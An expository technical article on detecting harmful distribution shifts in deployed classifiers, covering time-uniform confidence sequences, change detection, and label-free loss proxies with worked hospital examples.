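# Monitoring the risk of deployed machine-learning models without labels, using loss proxies

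## Tracking a deployed model's risk when labels are available

Risk monitoring means checking whether a deployed machine-learning model's average error has risen above the level its developers measured before release. Developers test a model on data that resemble its training data, so the error rate they find predicts later error well only while new inputs come from the same population. That seldom lasts long, because customers, cameras and diseases change. Statisticians call any such change in the data a distribution shift.

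A hospital might install a classifier that estimates each patient's probability of lung cancer from a chest scan. Before release, the classifier was wrong on 5 percent of a thousand scans with confirmed diagnoses. A year later, the hospital has a new scanner and takes referrals from a second district, and the error rate could be 5 percent or 15. The hospital can't tell which at the time, because biopsies and follow-up visits settle a diagnosis only months after the scan. If no diagnoses ever come back, a monitor has to use loss proxies, which are scores computed from only the input and the model that stand in for the missing errors. The methods that do this extend a simpler alarm, designed by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, for when the diagnoses do arrive, however late.

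### Losses, risks and harmful shifts

The source distribution, P_0, is the distribution of the labelled data on which the model's makers measure its normal performance. They hold out a calibration set of labelled examples from P_0, which they don't use for training. The test stream is the sequence of inputs that arrive during deployment, one at a time or in batches. The inputs at step k come from a distribution P_k, which may differ from both P_0 and P_{k-1}.

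A loss, written z, is a number that scores one prediction against the right answer. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. The Brier loss also depends on the predicted probabilities. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) defines it as half the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the model's probability for the class and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). If the classifier gives a healthy patient a 0.8 probability of cancer, the Brier loss is ½(0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.64. If it gives 0.55, the 0-1 loss is still 1, but the Brier loss is only 0.30. Averaged over many patients, the Brier loss reflects both how often the top class is wrong and how well the probabilities match actual frequencies.

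Both losses lie between 0 and 1, and the theory needs the loss to be bounded. The logarithmic loss can be arbitrarily large for a single confident mistake, so no finite sample can guarantee an accurate estimate of its average without further assumptions about the data.

The risk of a model p on a distribution is its expected loss there; with 0-1 loss this is the error rate. R_0(p) is the source risk and R_k(p) the risk at step k. The running test risk is the average of the risks over all steps since deployment began:

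R̄_t(p) = (R_1(p) + R_2(p) + … + R_t(p)) / t

The operator also picks a tolerance, ε_tol, the largest rise above the source risk that should not trigger an alarm. A distribution shift is harmful if it raises the running test risk above the source risk by more than ε_tol, and benign otherwise.

Many shifts are benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example with two classes of points in the plane, each a round Gaussian cloud. If the centres are four units apart, the clouds barely overlap, and a classifier built for data with 70 percent of points in class 1 still works when that share drops to 30 percent. If the centres are two units apart, the class proportions start to matter. When class 1 makes up a quarter of the source data, their formula implies that the best classifier for that mix misclassifies about 33 percent of class 1 and 6 percent of class 0, for a source risk of roughly 0.127. The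 risk rises linearly with the share of class 1, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the shift is benign until the share reaches about 44 percent. If the share falls instead, the classifier becomes more accurate than it was on the source data.

An alarm for any shift at all would go off in each of these cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test a pair of hypotheses about the risk itself:

H_0: R̄_t(p) ≤ R_0(p) + ε_tol for every t ≥ 1

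H_1: R̄_t(p) > R_0(p) + ε_tol for at least one t ≥ 1

The null hypothesis H_0 covers the whole life of the deployment. The test points must be independent of one another, but their distribution may jump, drift or return to an earlier state. An operator who prefers a relative criterion can replace the right-hand side with (1 + ε_tol)R_0(p), and one whose contract sets a limit can use a fixed number, such as an error rate of 20 percent.

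### Why an ordinary confidence interval fails

The hospital cannot observe the true running risk directly, but it can use the losses on past patients to compute a lower confidence bound, which the true running risk exceeds with, say, 90 percent probability. A natural procedure would be to recompute the bound every evening and raise an alarm when it exceeds R_0 + ε_tol.

The 90 percent applies only to one evening, fixed in advance, and each further look is another chance to be wrong. An average of t losses typically differs from its expectation by about σ/√t, where σ is the standard deviation of a single loss, and an ordinary bound allows for a fixed multiple of that. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations grow, relative to σ/√t, like √(2 log log t). This growth is extremely slow but unbounded, so if the average is watched forever, its deviation will eventually exceed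 any fixed multiple of σ/√t with probability 1. A false alarm is therefore certain if the true running risk is exactly on the line, and much more likely than the nominal 10 percent if the risk is a little below it.

Errors from repeated checking appear early. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated tosses of a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads and computed the usual 90 percent lower bound on that chance at up to 100 points between the 20th and the 1,000th toss. With a single check, the bound exceeded 0.6 in no more than a tenth of the runs, as intended, but with repeated checks it did so at least once in far more than a tenth.

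One fix is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for instance by giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i². This is valid but makes the bounds looser than necessary, because it treats each evening's data as new even though they are nearly the same as the previous evening's. In the same coin experiment, the corrected bounds were clearly looser than bounds designed for continual checking.

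Such a design is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that hold at all time steps at once with a stated probability. For a lower bound L_t on the running test risk the requirement is

P( R̄_t(p) ≥ L_t for all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α_test

An ordinary bound satisfies the same inequality for each t separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a time-uniform bound differs only in placing "for all t" inside the probability statement. Operators can therefore check the time-uniform bound as often as they like, stop at any time, or continue past a planned end date without invalidating it.

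The price is width. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula which, for losses between 0 and 1, puts the two-sided bounds at

average loss ± 0.85 √( (log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t )

After 10,000 losses, with α = 0.05, the margin is 0.021, compared with about 0.010 for an ordinary 95 percent interval when losses are as variable as coin tosses. Howard and colleagues keep the ratio of the two margins below two over five orders of magnitude in t, using a sharper construction that requires numerical computation.

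That formula allows for the most variable losses possible. A model with an error rate of 5 percent has losses with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. An empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence gives a tighter bound when losses vary less. It predicts each new loss as the average of the earlier ones, then adds the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss to a running total V_t. The margin at step t is u(V_t)/t, where u is a boundary function that grows slightly faster than the square root of V_t. Since V_t is about σ²t, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses, the margin shrinks roughly like σ√(log t / t).

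More important for monitoring, this bound does not require the losses to share one mean. It covers the running test risk, which is the average of the expected losses at each step. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a bound derived from betting, which is tighter for small samples but assumes a common mean and so fails under drift. The version of empirical Bernstein that they and Schirmer and colleagues use has no closed form, so software solves for u numerically. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) has since provided a closed-form version that also follows a changing mean.

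### The alarm and its guarantee

The source risk needs a bound too, in the other direction. The calibration set has a fixed size N and the makers use it once, so an ordinary upper bound U suffices, with P(R_0(p) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α_source. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = average calibration loss + √( log(1/α_source) / (2N) )

For N = 1,000 and α_source = 0.025, the margin is 0.043. Schirmer and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which gives a valid but wider margin of 0.061. Bounds that adapt to the variance give a smaller margin here too. In the simulation with the overlapping clouds, Podkopaev and Ramdas got a margin of about 0.025 from 1,000 points.

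The alarm fires at the first step t at which

L_t > U + ε_tol

In the hospital example, the measured source error and the tolerance are both 0.05, and adding Hoeffding's margin gives an alarm threshold of 0.143. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the running error rate exceeds this threshold, so the observed error rate must be even higher.

The proof that false alarms are rare takes a few lines. Assume H_0, so that R̄_t ≤ R_0 + ε_tol at every step, and suppose for the moment that both bounds are correct: L_t ≤ R̄_t for all t, and R_0 ≤ U. Then at every step

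L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_0 + ε_tol ≤ U + ε_tol

and the alarm cannot fire. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. The lower bound is wrong at some step with probability at most α_test, and the upper bound is wrong with probability at most α_source. The probability that one or the other fails is no larger than the sum (this is the union bound, which holds whether or not the two failures are related). So

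P( the alarm ever fires, given H_0 ) ≤ α_source + α_test

The false-alarm probability is the chance that an alarm is ever raised when no harmful shift has occurred. Controlling it requires a confidence sequence because the alarm may fire at any time t, so L_t must be correct at all times simultaneously. The operator chooses how to divide the allowed false-alarm probability between the two bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically assign half to each, while Schirmer and colleagues divide a total of 0.2 into 0.175 for the test stream and 0.025 for the source.

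The proof holds for any kind of model p and any shift in the data, but it requires labels. The labels can arrive late or in batches. If only some inputs get labels, the bound applies only to those inputs. For example, if the hospital orders biopsies only for patients whom the classifier marks as suspicious, L_t bounds the error rate among those patients and does not account for cancers missed in other patients.

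### Experiments with labelled streams

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small convolutional network on clean images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They then fed it batches of 50 images, either clean or distorted in one of several ways, with a tolerance of 0.10, and ran each setting 50 times. The network showed no sign of deterioration on clean digits. Only translation, which shifts and deforms the whole digit, consistently harmed its performance. Translation is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human reader, so judging them by eye would have been misleading. The result held for five newly trained networks.

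In a second experiment, the model output a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the true label was missing from the set. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and had artificial fog added at three densities. At a tolerance of 0.05, only the densest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

For comparison, they also tested conformal test martingales, which are sequential tests of whether the data still behave like draws from one unchanging distribution. On the overlapping clouds, these tests reacted in much the same way to a slow benign drift (class 1 rising from 10 to 45 percent) and a slow harmful one (from 50 to 85 percent). They did not react at all when the shift was already in place at the first step, because the data did not change after that. A monitor that compares current risk with a measured source risk can still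 detect a harmful shift in that case.

The experiments use small models and mostly artificial shifts. The image experiments also favor the method in one respect, because each corrupted stream is corrupted from its first batch, so no earlier clean batches lower the running average.

### The cost of averaging since deployment

A deployed model usually does have a good past. Let the risk equal the source risk for T steps and then rise by Δ for good. After s further steps the running test risk exceeds the source risk by Δ·s/(T + s), and this passes the tolerance only when

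s > T · ε_tol / (Δ − ε_tol)

With T = 10,000, Δ = 0.20 and ε_tol = 0.05, the running risk crosses the threshold after about 3,333 further steps. In the hospital, that takes 67 days, during which the classifier makes about 670 more mistakes than it would have at its earlier error rate. A tighter confidence sequence cannot shorten this delay, which would remain even if every risk were known exactly, because under the hypothesis being tested a shift is harmful only once the running average crosses the threshold.

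Estimating the source risk lengthens the delay. If U is 0.043 above the true source risk, the line rises by the same amount and s grows to about 8,700, not counting the margin of L_t or the months that a diagnosis takes. The delay is also proportional to T, so a model that has performed well for ten times as long takes ten times as long to cross the line.

The same lag occurs in a drift simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, in which the share of class 1 starts at 25 percent and rises by ten percentage points after every 200 observations. With a tolerance of 0.05, the risk at a single step exceeds the allowed level at step 401, but the running risk, by the same arithmetic, does not exceed it until around step 945. Their alarm consistently detected the rise, but it was not due before then.

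One solution is to give up the guarantee over the model's whole lifetime. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the classical method of starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test fires, so that some test always begins close to the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) has a neater construction. At each step n, the method computes the usual confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and a second one backwards from the newest. After a change, the backward bounds settle around the new value because they use the most recent data first. The detector raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals no longer overlap.

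In exchange, the guarantee is now on the average run length, the expected number of steps to the first alarm when nothing has changed. If each confidence sequence has error level α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α). At α = 0.001, this allows a false alarm every 500 steps on average, which is every ten days for the hospital; raising the average to 1,000 days requires α = 0.00001. Shekhar and Ramdas also analyse a detector that uses only the forward sequence and keeps the lifetime guarantee. Its detection delay grows in proportion to the time of the change for early changes and roughly with the square root of that time for late ones. They can bound this delay only with high probability, not on average. Schirmer and colleagues also suggest switching to average run length for applications in which a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

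*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the null hypothesis that the expected loss, given the past, is at most a fixed level ε at every step, so low losses in one period cannot offset high losses in another. The test tracks the wealth of a fictitious gambler who starts with 1 and bets that each loss z will be higher than ε. After each label arrives, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + b(z − ε), where the stake b may depend only on earlier losses. The alarm goes off if the wealth reaches 1/δ. Under the null, the wealth does not grow on average for any choice of stakes, and the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ.

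Take ε = 0.1, a constant stake of 2 and δ = 0.1. Each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 0.1 the average factor is exactly 1. At an error rate of 0.3 the wealth typically passes 10 within about 15 steps, so this stake avoids the delay for a model that is bad from the outset. But at an error rate of 0.05 the wealth shrinks by about 15 percent a step, and after 10,000 steps it is so small that a later rise in risk would take thousands of steps to detect. How fast the test reacts to a late change thus depends on the rule for the stakes, which should fall close to zero while the model does well. Timans and colleagues have the label after every decision, so each stake can depend on all the earlier losses.

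All of this assumes that the model is fixed. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model's parameters on unlabelled test inputs as they arrive. The monitor then tracks a sequence of models p_1, p_2, … instead of a single p, and the running test risk becomes the average of each model's risk at its own step. If labels are available, the alarm needs almost no change, because L_t can use the losses of whichever model made each prediction. But test-time adaptation is usually used because there are no labels, and without them L_t cannot be computed.

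## What a loss proxy is and what it must tell us

Without labels, a monitor has to rely on a loss proxy, which Schirmer and colleagues write as

u = g(x, p)

where x is the input, p is the model, and g is a function that the operator chooses before deployment. In the hospital, u could measure how unsure the classifier is about a scan. A useful proxy tends to be high when the loss z is high, but how closely it has to follow the loss depends on how the monitor uses it.

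### Separation, ranking and calibration

The weakest requirement is that the proxy separate inputs with high losses from those with low ones. The operator picks a loss threshold τ, above which a loss counts as high, and a proxy threshold λ, and flags every input whose proxy value u exceeds λ. Whatever its exact values, the proxy separates well if most flagged inputs have high losses and most other inputs have low ones.

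Ranking is a stronger requirement. Of any two inputs, the one with the higher expected loss should have the higher proxy value. A proxy that ranks well can separate high from low losses at any threshold the operator chooses, not just at one τ.

The strongest requirement on a proxy u is that it equal the expected loss at every input, u(x) = E[z | x]. Its average over the test stream would then be the model's risk, and monitoring would require almost no labels.

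Suppose that six kinds of scan are equally common and that the classifier's expected 0-1 loss differs between them. The table compares three imaginary proxies.

| Kind of scan | Expected loss | Coarse proxy | Shrunken proxy | Constant proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.22 |
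| E | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.22 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.22 |

The coarse proxy separates the risky kinds D, E and F from the rest at λ = 0.5, but puts them in the wrong order. The shrunken proxy ranks all six kinds perfectly and separates the risky ones just as well at λ = 0.01. But its values are ten times too small, so taking their average as the error rate would give 2.2 percent instead of 22 percent.

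The constant proxy has the right average but cannot separate high-loss scans from low-loss ones. It is still calibrated in the usual sense. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls a model perfectly calibrated if, for every s, its predictions with confidence s are correct with probability s. For a proxy, this becomes E[z | u = v] = v for every value v that the proxy takes. The constant proxy meets this condition because its only value, 0.22, is the average loss over all scans. Schirmer and colleagues describe ranking as a much weaker requirement than calibration. That is true if calibration means matching the expected loss at each input, but calibration in the usual sense does not guarantee any ranking.

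Multiplying the shrunken proxy by ten would make it exact without changing its ranking, since no increasing transformation changes a ranking. Miscalibration is therefore easy to repair with labels from the right distribution, but a bad ranking needs a different score. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on classifiers that may abstain when their confidence is low, using three networks trained on small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by one fitted constant, consistently improved calibration but barely changed how well confidence ordered the predictions. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ordering most. The ordering also got worse under distribution shift, including on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

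No proxy can perfectly separate individual errors from correct predictions when the input does not determine the correct label. For example, the classifier is wrong on about 40 of every 100 scans of kind E, and nothing in the scans shows which 40.

### Proxies from the model's own output

The cheapest proxy is one minus the highest class probability:

u = 1 − max_c p(x)_c

where p(x)_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. If the classifier gives a patient a 0.8 probability of cancer, u is 0.2. The model has already computed these probabilities, so the proxy needs no extra training and almost no extra computation. Schirmer and colleagues justify it by writing out the chance of an error at x, with ŷ for the predicted class and 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

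P(error | x) = Σ_c P(y = c | x) · 1[c ≠ ŷ] ≈ Σ_c p(x)_c · 1[c ≠ ŷ] = 1 − max_c p(x)_c

The first equality holds because the model is wrong exactly when the true class is not ŷ. The approximation replaces the true class probabilities with the model's own. If the model is calibrated only in the usual sense, the two sides agree on average over inputs with the same confidence, but not necessarily for each input.

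The same substitution works for other losses. For the Brier loss it gives ½(1 − Σ_c p(x)_c²), which is 0.16 for the patient with a 0.8 probability of cancer. With two classes, this ranks inputs in the same order as one minus the highest probability, so a monitor that needs only separation can use either. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, point out that a model can estimate its own loss correctly and still be badly calibrated. For example, a classifier that gives every patient a 0.5 probability of cancer correctly estimates its Brier loss as 0.25 for each of them, however many have cancer.

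One minus the model's confidence is a misleading loss proxy when the model is confidently wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, show an image that one network misclassified with confidence 0.991 and another classified correctly with confidence 0.245, so the proxy is 0.009 for the error and 0.755 for the correct answer. To correct this, they average the confidence over similar test images with the same predicted class. This helped them compare many networks on one data set, but it brought no noticeable improvement when they kept the network fixed and changed the data, as happens in monitoring.

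The energy score also uses only the model's output, but before the model converts its raw class scores, the logits m(x)_c, into probabilities:

u = −log Σ_c exp(m(x)_c)

Large logits give a low energy. Researchers use energy mainly to detect inputs unlike the training data, which tend to produce small logits. But an unfamiliar input is not necessarily one the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that one scan produces the logits 10 and 10, and another produces 1 and −1. Their energies are about −10.7 and −1.1, so a monitor would flag the second scan first. Yet the classifier is 88 percent confident on the second scan and gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on the first. This can happen because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Similarly, a scan from a new machine may look unfamiliar but contain an obvious tumour, while an ordinary scan may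 show a borderline spot. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the looser risk bounds they got from energy to this mismatch between unfamiliarity and error.

Another proxy uses the distance to the nearest class prototype:

u = min_c ‖f(x) − w_c‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer, and w_c is the last layer's weight vector for class c, which serves as a prototype, or typical example, of that class. The proxy requires computing one distance per class. An input far from every prototype gets a high value because it resembles none of the classes. An input midway between two prototypes also gets a fairly high value, so the proxy reflects some ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity. Schirmer and colleagues introduced this proxy for adaptation methods that rescale the last layer and so leave little variation in the class probabilities.

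### Proxies from additional models

An error estimator is a second model, r̂, that predicts the first model's loss from the input, so that u = r̂(x). *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains one on half of the calibration set and keeps the other half for choosing thresholds. The labelled examples used to train the estimator should not come from the first model's training data, where its losses are misleadingly low. Training the estimator and running it on every input also takes extra compute.

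Amoukou and colleagues argue that predicting a model's error can be easier than predicting the label when errors concentrate in a recognisable group. A second model can therefore be useful as an error estimator even if it could not replace the first. In one of their examples, an image classifier does badly on photographs of men with blond hair, and the estimator only has to recognise those photographs, without predicting the correct label for any of them. In the hospital, it could learn that the classifier often fails on blurred scans without learning to interpret them. The estimator also has to predict only the size of an error, not its direction. For flagging inputs, even a rough ordering by error size is enough, as they confirm in experiments with weak estimators.

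An error estimator can also detect failures that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect. *LOCUS* (2026) gives the example of a linear model fitted to curved data. The model has large losses in regions where its predictive variance is low, because the variance reflects noise and scarce data but not the error from fitting a line to a curve. A score fitted to the losses detects this error.

Gollakota and colleagues worked out when an error estimator can beat the model's own estimate of its loss. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer and 100 of them have it, so it is calibrated on the group as a whole. Of the 200 heavy smokers in the group, 60 have cancer, compared with 40 of the other 800 patients. The classifier's own estimate of its Brier loss is 0.09 for everyone, but the true average is 0.25 for the smokers and 0.05 for the rest. An error estimator that takes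 smoking into account can tell the two groups apart, but the classifier's probabilities cannot, because they are the same for every patient.

But the hospital could use the same discovery to fix the classifier, by raising the smokers' probability to 0.3 and lowering the others' to 0.05. Gollakota and colleagues prove that, for two-class problems in general, an error estimator improves on the model's own estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some subgroup that the estimator can identify. The size of the improvement gives upper and lower bounds on the size of the miscalibration. In their experiments on bank and credit data, error estimators gained almost nothing over well-calibrated models such as logistic regression and random forests. The main exception is when the estimator can use extra information, such as medical histories that the hospital has but the makers of the classifier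 never saw.

These results concern the accuracy of loss estimates on a single distribution. They do not show that the most accurate estimator on the source distribution will still be the most accurate after a shift.

Disagreement between models needs no labels beyond those used in training. The operator trains K further models for the same task and computes the fraction of them that contradict the deployed one:

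u = (1/K) Σ_j 1[ŷ_j(x) ≠ ŷ(x)]

where ŷ_j(x) is the class that model j predicts. The rationale is that separately trained models tend to differ where the training data do not settle the answer. Under suitable calibration conditions, earlier theoretical work showed that the rate at which two models disagree equals their error rate on average, so that the second model's answer can stand in for the label. The cost is K training runs and K extra predictions per input, though some methods save the training by comparing several runs of one network with random units switched off. There are also sequential tests built on disagreement.

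Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer. If every training scan came from the old scanner, all K models may misread the same artefact from the new one. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists this problem alongside confident errors, which uncertainty scores miss, and drift in the auxiliary model, which makes error estimators unreliable. It recommends combining several signals because no single one detects every kind of failure.

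### Putting the proxy straight into the labelled alarm

Researchers used average confidence to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data before they built alarms on it. The basic version averages the highest class probability over all test inputs and uses the result as the accuracy estimate. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2020) first recalibrated each confidence. It grouped labelled examples by confidence into bins of width 0.1 and measured the accuracy in each bin. If the model was right on 85 percent of the examples with confidence between 0.9 and 1, every unlabelled input in that range counted as 0.85. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) explained that this step matters because estimating accuracy requires scores that are correct as probabilities, and a model can choose the right class without them as long as that class gets the highest score. *Estimating Performance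 for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) still starts from the average confidence but fits a separate correction for each class, because confidence is often biased against rare classes, and medical data commonly has such classes.

The naive plug-in method applies this idea to monitoring. It takes the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas and replaces every test loss z with the proxy value u, but leaves the source bound U unchanged.

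The resulting confidence sequence is valid for the average expected proxy value since deployment began, ū_t, rather than for the running test risk, R̄_t. With high probability, the lower bound satisfies L_t ≤ ū_t at all times, but the proof that false alarms are rare requires L_t ≤ R̄_t. The proof would still hold if ū_t never exceeded R̄_t, but nothing ensures that. More data doesn't help, because it brings L_t closer to ū_t, not to R̄_t.

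In the hospital example, the source error is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 0.143. Suppose the new scanner raises the error rate to 0.25 from the first day, but the classifier is overconfident on the new scans, with an average confidence of 0.92. The average proxy value is then 0.08. After 10,000 scans, with a margin of 0.021, an alarm that used labels would have a lower bound of about 0.23 and would have fired long before. The plug-in bound is about 0.06 and will almost certainly never reach the threshold.

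Now suppose nothing has changed and the error rate is still 0.05, but the classifier is underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.80. The average proxy value is 0.20, and the plug-in alarm fires after roughly 1,300 scans, or 26 days. Collecting more scans only makes this false alarm more certain.

An operator would notice the second problem on the calibration set, where the average proxy value is 0.20 and the error rate is 0.05, and could subtract the difference of 0.15 from later averages. This works only while the difference stays the same. If a shift raises the error rate to 0.25 and the classifier is well calibrated on the new scans, the average proxy value is also 0.25. The corrected value is then 0.10, and the alarm does not go off.

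Such changes are realistic. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models are typically underconfident on familiar data and become better calibrated or slightly overconfident under shift, while older models become much more overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on classifiers of satellite images. With the constant fitted on clean images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under heavy artificial cloud was 0.403, compared with 0.400 without scaling. Ensembles helped only partly. Labels from the source distribution cannot show how far confidence will be from accuracy on another distribution.

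The plug-in alarm also fails in experiments. Schirmer and colleagues added increasing noise to a stream of ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) and monitored a fixed model and an adapting one, each with 0-1 loss and with Brier loss. With one minus the model's highest class probability as the proxy, the plug-in alarm missed the harmful shift in three of these four cases. On yearbook portraits from later decades than the training data, it missed the rise in error with every adaptation method tested. It also raised a false alarm on unshifted ImageNet photographs when the model was adapting by a method called CoTTA.

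The plug-in alarm was unreliable even with a trained error estimator. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular data sets. It detected 67 percent of the harmful shifts, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. They also used US census data to test a model trained in one state in 2014 on predicting incomes in other states and years. There, the alarm detected only 1 percent of the harmful shifts. A likely reason is that a weak estimator's predictions all lie close to the average source loss, so their mean hardly changes when the true loss rises.

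A few labels from the test stream would remove the bias. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) averages confidence over many unlabelled inputs and then adds the average difference between correctness and confidence on a labelled sample. This accuracy estimate is unbiased if both sets come from the same distribution. The hospital cannot apply this correction to its new scans because its labelled scans all come from the source distribution.

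*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy by counting confident predictions instead of averaging confidences. The method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source examples above it matches the model's accuracy on them. It then predicts the accuracy on new data as the share of inputs above the same threshold. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Inputs below the threshold are flagged, and their share is the estimated error rate. Overconfidence does less damage here than it does to an average, because the choice of λ can compensate for a uniform compression of the proxy values. But the estimate equals the true error rate only if the method flags exactly as many correct predictions as it misses errors. If the new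 scanner lowers the classifier's confidence on many scans that it still classifies correctly, the estimated error rate will be too high, and an alarm based on it can still be false.

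## From flagged inputs to a lower bound on risk

A monitor can raise an alarm using a lower bound on the true error rate, without estimating the rate itself. This bound is the flagged rate on the test stream minus an allowance for false flags, which comes from labelled source data. Amoukou and colleagues introduced the bound, and Schirmer and colleagues extended it to expected losses.

### The bound for error rates

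Suppose the hospital has a second classifier that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays. The proxy u is one minus the classifier's confidence, and the monitor flags every X-ray with u above the proxy threshold λ. Each X-ray belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the monitor flags it and whether the classifier misreads it. The table shows the size of each group on the source distribution and after the hospital switches to a portable X-ray machine.

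| Per 100 X-rays | Source | Portable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and misread | 7 | 26 |
| Flagged but read correctly (false flags) | 5 | 4 |
| Misread but not flagged (misses) | 3 | 6 |
| Read correctly and not flagged | 85 | 64 |
| All flagged | 12 | 30 |
| All misread | 10 | 32 |

The hospital can estimate the whole source column from its calibration set. In the other column, it can observe only that the monitor flags 30 of every 100 X-rays.

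The misread X-rays are the flagged ones, minus the false flags, plus the misses:

error rate = flagged rate − false-flag rate + miss rate

On the source distribution this gives 12 − 5 + 3 = 10 percent, and with the portable machine it gives 30 − 4 + 6 = 32 percent. The equation holds for any proxy, however poor, because it only rearranges the group counts.

Schirmer and colleagues write PFP_k for the false-flag rate at step k and PFN_k for the miss rate (the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative). With 0-1 loss, and with a comma for "and", these are

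PFP_k = P_k(u_k > λ, z_k = 0)

PFN_k = P_k(u_k ≤ λ, z_k = 1)

Let F̄_t be the average flagged rate over the first t steps. Averaging the equation over those steps gives

R̄_t = F̄_t − avg PFP_k + avg PFN_k

Only F̄_t can be estimated without labels. Amoukou and colleagues deal with the other two terms separately. The miss rate cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side smaller. They then replace the average false-flag rate on the stream with the source rate PFP_0, on the assumption that the stream's rate is no higher. This leaves

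R̄_t ≥ F̄_t − PFP_0

Schirmer and colleagues reach the same bound under the weaker assumption that the average false-flag rate on the stream is at most PFP_0 plus the average miss rate. The bound therefore still holds when the false-flag rate exceeds PFP_0, as long as enough misses offset the excess. Checking either assumption requires labels from the stream.

For the portable machine, the bound is 30 − 5 = 25 percent, and the true error rate is 32 percent. Six of the seven missing points are the misses, and the other is the fall in false flags from 5 to 4. In general, the bound falls short of the true risk by

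PFP_0 − avg PFP_k + avg PFN_k

Schirmer and colleagues compute this gap in experiments where they have the test labels. If the gap is negative, the bound is invalid, and if it is large, the bound is too loose to be very useful.

The hospital accepts a rise of 5 points, so the limit on the error rate is 10 + 5 = 15 percent. Ignoring sampling error, the alarm fires when F̄_t − PFP_0 exceeds that limit, or

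F̄_t > R_0 + PFP_0 + ε_tol = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20

The monitor flags 12 percent of the source X-rays, so the flagged rate has to rise by two thirds, to 20 percent, before the alarm fires. The portable machine's rate of 30 percent is well above that threshold.

The error rate at which the alarm fires depends on how many errors the monitor misses. An alarm based on the true error rate would fire at 15 percent. If false flags stay at 5 percent of inputs and misses at 3 percent, a flagged rate of 20 percent corresponds to an error rate of 18 percent. But misses usually become more common as errors do. If the monitor keeps flagging seven errors out of ten, as it did on the source data, the error rate has to reach 15/0.7, or about 21 percent, before the alarm fires.

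A proxy threshold at either extreme makes the bound useless. If λ is so low that the monitor flags every X-ray, F̄_t is always 1 and PFP_0 is 0.90, so the bound stays at the source error rate of 0.10 regardless of how the classifier performs. If λ is so high that the monitor flags nothing, the bound is zero.

### From errors to high losses

Many losses can take more than two values. A model that predicts house prices is nearly always off by some amount, and the Brier loss of a correct prediction is rarely exactly zero. Amoukou and colleagues therefore choose a loss threshold τ and track how often the loss z exceeds it. A false flag is now a flagged input with z ≤ τ, and a miss is an unflagged input with z > τ.

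Let Q_k = P_k(z_k > τ) be the probability of a high loss at step k, and Q̄_t its average over the first t steps. The derivation has the same steps as before:

Q̄_t = avg P_k(u_k > λ, z_k > τ) + avg P_k(u_k ≤ λ, z_k > τ)

≥ avg P_k(u_k > λ, z_k > τ)

= F̄_t − avg P_k(u_k > λ, z_k ≤ τ)

≥ F̄_t − PFP_0

The first line splits the high losses into flagged and missed ones, and the second drops the missed ones. The third rewrites the flagged high losses as all flagged inputs minus the false flags. The last line uses the assumption about false flags. With 0-1 loss and any τ between 0 and 1, a high loss is an error, and the result is the bound on the error rate.

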